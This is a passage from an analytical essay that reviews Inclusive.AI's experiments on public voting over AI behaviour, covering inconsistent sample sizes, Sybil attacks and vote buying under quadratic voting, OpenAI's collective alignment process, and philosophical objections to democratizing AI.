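The sample size for the image experiment is 183 in the interim report, 177 in the journal paper and 235 on the University of Illinois project page. The interim report and the journal paper both count 102 people from the Global South, so the difference of six comes from the blind US group, which has 81 people in the interim report and 75 in the journal paper. None of the three accounts explains the differences.

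The team doesn't seem to have recalculated everything after those six people dropped out. The interim report and the journal paper give the same average satisfaction scores, coefficients for perceptions and demographic percentages. The demographic percentages fit a sample of 184, which matches neither version. Losing six people is unlikely to change the broad findings, but it could move a p-value of 0.044 or 0.046 across the significance threshold.

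Sharma and colleagues base some of their broader claims on comparisons they never tested. In both papers, they say that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have. Nobody in either experiment voted under that rule, and the video experiment didn't specifically recruit marginalized people. Sharma and colleagues also say that the results indicate greater satisfaction than when a company decides alone, but no group experienced and rated a company's decision.

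No group voted without a discussion, and participants didn't vote both before and after it, so the experiments can't measure how much discussion changed people's choices. Some participants said the discussion helped them refine their preferences. In exit interviews after the image experiment, many said they had learned from other people's views but still voted according to their own preferences.

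## Should the public decide AI behavior this way?

Sharma makes a good case that people should have a say in how an AI system behaves when it affects their lives. The case for doing this through DAO-style votes is weaker, mainly because companies don't have to follow the result. One group of critics discusses Inclusive.AI, and another discusses the OpenAI program that funded it. The rest write about public participation in AI generally, but several of their objections also apply to Inclusive.AI.

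### Sharma's case

Companies such as OpenAI write internal policies on what their models may say or depict, then train the models to follow them. Sharma and colleagues accept that this gives developers control, but object that the people these policies affect have no part in writing them.

Sharma told Penn State that surveys collect opinions but don't let people discuss ideas, learn from one another or reach a decision together. Even after a discussion, a majority vote may not be enough, because the outcome can affect a small group far more than everyone else. Sharma therefore wants a system that reflects broad public opinion but still protects minorities on sensitive issues.

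In the Be My Eyes dispute, for example, the app's AI service suddenly stopped describing people in photographs. Sharma and colleagues say in the interim report that sudden changes like this can leave blind users unable to do routine tasks. The company could have learned from a survey that these users were unhappy. In a discussion, the users might also have worked out a compromise, such as having the app describe a stranger's clothes and expression without identifying the person. A vote open to everyone who uses AI would have helped them little, because sighted people greatly outnumber blind people and rarely need such descriptions.

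Sharma and colleagues present the change in this example as a privacy decision, but a vote among blind users would leave out the people in the photographs, who have an interest in their own privacy.

To bring the process into everyday products, Sharma and colleagues propose a "Challenge this Response" button. In the video paper, they suggest adding it to ChatGPT as a plugin. Someone who found an answer biased or harmful would press the button and offer a different view. Other users would join a live discussion and vote on suggested improvements, and developers would receive the disputed answers and the results. People could then raise problems they had run into, instead of discussing a topic researchers had picked. But the users with the strongest complaints would probably press the button most, so the votes might not represent everyone else.

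The team also suggests uses in medicine and lending. Patients, public health experts and ethicists could discuss what went wrong if an AI gave misleading information about vaccine safety. A bank's customers, its compliance officers and community representatives could vote on the fairness standards an AI must meet when it approves loans.

A public vote is better suited to questions about lending than to questions about vaccine safety. A bank might aim to approve loans at equal rates across groups or to treat people with the same credit record identically, and choosing between these aims is partly a value judgment. Whether a vaccine is safe is a factual question, which a vote can't settle, though patients could still help decide how an AI should explain the risks.

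### Would a vote change anything?

Some participants had doubts about deciding AI behavior by public vote. One blind participant in the image experiment feared that developers would put commercial needs first or decide that meeting disabled people's needs was too much work. In the video experiment, some Republicans and independents worried that they wouldn't be able to see what developers did after the vote.

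These doubts were reasonable. OpenAI had said from the start that the results would not bind it, and no public record seems to show that it changed DALL·E because of the vote. In their survey of research on blockchains and AI, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe that AI companies have little commercial reason to give up control unless regulation or competition pushes them to. Balietti and colleagues warn that even DAOs may not honor votes held off-chain.

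Sharma and colleagues respond by calling for government guidelines and later audits to check that companies comply. This could work, but legislators would first have to require companies to obey such votes. Auditors would also need a decision precise enough to check. "Track and apply user preferences", the leading option among Global South participants, could describe many different products, including some that its supporters would dislike.

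OpenAI has since used public input, but by a different method. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a new version of the document that defines how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI said it was also running pilot studies with around 1,000 people to prepare for much broader public input.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a fuller process that August. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is open to dispute, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by following the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

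The 80% figure may make the document look better than it is. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which might partly explain why the model agreed with people.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. OpenAI thus says that public input led it to change its rules, and there is no comparable evidence for Inclusive.AI. But the participants judged the answers without discussing them with each other, and had no vote on the proposed changes. OpenAI also focused on preferences that were common across the group and left disagreements among participants for future research. The process therefore resembles the surveys that Sharma criticizes, with OpenAI still making the final decision.

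OpenAI's account of this work doesn't mention Inclusive.AI. Some lessons may have carried over informally, since Tyna Eloundou was a core contributor to the 2025 project and had co-written the January 2024 update in which OpenAI promised pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. In a later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment.

### Does the vote need a blockchain?

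Allen and colleagues criticize Inclusive.AI and similar projects for using blockchain for voting without seriously exploring what else the technology could offer. They also point out that quadratic voting and other DAO voting methods don't require a blockchain. Many of these critics belong to a research initiative on cryptocurrencies, so they have no obvious reason to play down the technology.

A smart contract can carry out Compound's votes, but it can't change an AI model that runs on a company's own computers. As a partial remedy, Allen and colleagues suggest that developers deposit money and lose it if they fail to prove they trained a model as the voters decided. Methods for proving this exist, but they are far from ready for the most advanced models.

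Sharma and colleagues' best reply is that auditors could use the blockchain to see how people agreed on a change and which arguments they made. They add that a company could use the record in a legal dispute to show that it had consulted the public. However, the design in the journal paper keeps discussions off-chain, so auditors would have to trust an ordinary server for the arguments.

Each vote carries the voter's digital signature, which makes it easier to verify. This would be useful if OpenAI ran the ballot itself, since voters might suspect the company of altering the count. But anyone can publish signed votes on an ordinary website, so a blockchain would mainly make them harder to delete or rewrite later.

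### Fake accounts and bought votes

Quadratic voting limits the influence of large token holders only if each person has one account. Someone who puts 40 tokens on an option from a single account casts √40, or about 6.3, votes. If the same person splits the tokens evenly over 16 accounts, each account has 2.5 tokens, and together they cast 16 × √2.5, or about 25.3, votes. In general, T tokens spread evenly over k accounts give √(kT) votes, so 16 accounts give four times as many votes as one.

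Fake accounts do even more damage if the organizers hand out new tokens to each account, as Inclusive.AI did.

| Rule | One account with 40 tokens | 16 accounts with 2.5 tokens each | 16 accounts with 40 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 40 | 40 | 640 |
| Quadratic | 6.3 | 25.3 | 101.2 |

Under weighted voting, people gain no advantage by splitting their tokens among several accounts, but neither voting rule can withstand an attacker who gets new tokens with each account. The experiments were less exposed to this, known as a Sybil attack, because the team recruited and screened the participants. A public version that required only an email address would be easy to attack. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest checking people's biometrics or identity documents.

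Some such check seems unavoidable. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a paper on proving that a person stands behind an online visit, cites the computer scientist John Douceur's result that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities. An authority that gave each person one credential could easily stop these attacks. But an authority that everyone in the world trusts is hard to establish, and requests for sensitive information drive users away.

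Sharma has studied this problem separately in *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025), which examines digital credentials that let people prove they are human without giving a website any other personal information. A person first shows evidence of identity to an issuer, such as a government or a company, which then provides a credential the person can use on many sites. The sites check it with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For voting, the issuer must also make sure that nobody gets more than one credential.

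Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, mostly in the US and Europe, about using these credentials for banking, healthcare, social media and other services. Some liked the idea of keeping bots out of online games and paid surveys. Others worried that issuers would gain too much power, or didn't know what a company would keep after scanning their irises. One participant on the US West Coast objected to traveling for the scan. Participants suggested credentials that expire, regular biometric checks and government supervision of issuers.

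For most services, people preferred to prove their identity with a government document. For AI applications, the case closest to Inclusive.AI, they most often chose a phone number. Phone numbers are a poor defense against Sybil attacks because one person can obtain several. This suggests that the identity checks people find acceptable may not be effective, though the sample was small and 65% had a technology background, so their preferences may not be typical.

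Strict checks could also exclude the people Inclusive.AI is meant to include. Ide and Sharma note that some systems need good lighting and a suitable camera, and that registering for India's biometric identity system can be difficult in rural areas. A blind person may find it especially hard to take a usable photograph of their own face.

Personhood credentials can't stop someone from paying 16 real people for their votes, which works as well as creating 16 fake accounts. In the interim report, Sharma and colleagues concede that a black market in votes is hard to suppress under quadratic voting. They add that language models simulating voters could be prevented from trading, but a simulated vote would give up the direct participation the project is supposed to provide. Secret ballots would help more because a buyer couldn't check how a seller had voted, but DAO votes are generally public.

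### Who chooses the options?

On Inclusive.AI, the researchers turned participants' ideas into a ballot, but they left out the option to choose from several pictures, which both groups in the image experiment had asked for. No voting rule can correct for this, because people can only vote for options on the ballot.

This is a common problem in participatory projects. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) draws on interviews with researchers and practitioners, who said that constraints from the top of their organizations largely determined what was open for discussion and who took part. Whoever ran a project had the most authority over how people participated, even when the aim was to empower the participants.

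Sharma and colleagues plan to let users, policymakers and regulators write proposals. Before the formal vote, the community would give informal feedback on a draft, a step DAOs call a "temperature check".

Open proposals would be an improvement, but someone would still control the agenda. Thousands of users could submit overlapping or impractical ideas, and somebody would have to combine and select them. Well-organized groups might also dominate, as companies and well-known individuals did at Compound. A "none of these" option would be simple to add and could at least show when voters disliked the whole list.

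### Large publics and small groups

*Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) examines why participation fits badly with the way companies build AI. Its criticism is general, not a review of Inclusive.AI. *Participatory AI* (2025), a paper on Scandinavian approaches to design, summarizes the conflicts it found. Companies develop AI centrally, but participation is spread across many communities. Companies also sort the public into groups they can count, while communities define themselves. And companies tend to see public input as a means to a better product rather than as an end in itself.

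The conflict over how to define groups applies to Inclusive.AI. The researchers chose to group people from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria as "the Global South", though people in these countries may have few interests in common.

Sharma and colleagues cite Young's paper and argue that DAO methods could ease the conflict by letting people around the world take part anonymously. They also say the platform could handle many more users because discussions take place off-chain. But people's time is likely to limit the number of users before computing power does. Paying a million people $40 each, the rate in the image experiment, would cost $40 million for a single question. Without payment, turnout could be as low as it is in many DAOs.

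Sharma and colleagues propose a "governance jury", a rotating panel of randomly chosen people, mainly to prevent a clique from taking over. It would also reduce the total effort, because a few people could study a question properly on behalf of many. But a small random jury might include no blind people, so questions about accessibility would need a jury drawn from the users they affect.

Young and colleagues think participation needs investment comparable to what companies have spent on scaling AI. In a later article, *Participatory AI begin with the most affected people*, Young writes that the conflict can be resolved and that affected communities can direct developers toward real problems. Another answer is to work on a smaller scale, as Moats and Ganguly (2024) recommend in *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, their comment on OpenAI's grant program. Allen and colleagues describe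 one way to do this, in which different communities would govern their own versions of an open model.

Small groups could also end up with too much influence for their share of the population. Sharma and colleagues warn that quadratic voting may cause this. But in a single vote like theirs, the bigger risk comes from giving a group extra tokens, and quadratic voting reduces that risk.

Suppose 95 sighted people have 100 tokens each and all back one option, while five blind people back another. To match the 95, each of the five would need 1,900 tokens under weighted voting and 36,100 under quadratic voting. Sharma's two ways of protecting minorities, extra tokens and quadratic voting, therefore work against each other.

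The example also doesn't settle whether five people should be able to match 95. Someone has to judge how much more the decision matters to the five, and so far the researchers have done that. Limiting the vote to people the decision affects avoids having to weight one group's votes against another's, but someone still has to decide who counts as affected.

### Is democratizing AI the wrong aim?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He objects that wider participation doesn't answer a real need for democratic legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and takes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. He also thinks it would lead people to overlook important moral problems, and that it is the wrong response to the injustices behind the demand for participation. He would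 rather improve the democratic quality of the public bodies that carry out collective decisions.

The objection about duplication is strong for lending. Many countries already have laws against discrimination in credit and regulators to enforce them, and a vote by a bank's customers couldn't override those laws. The objection about resources also has some force, because people with spare time and good internet access would find it easiest to take part. Most participants in the image experiment were young and had degrees.

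In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratizing AI that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They defend the general aim, which could take many forms besides voting with tokens.

Sharma's position partly overlaps with Himmelreich's, since Sharma wants governments to make companies comply, but the two differ over whether users should vote on a model's behavior. Himmelreich's case is weakest for choices that the law leaves open, such as the picture an image generator produces when someone asks for "a nurse". Legislators are unlikely to settle that, so without public input, the company will decide it alone.
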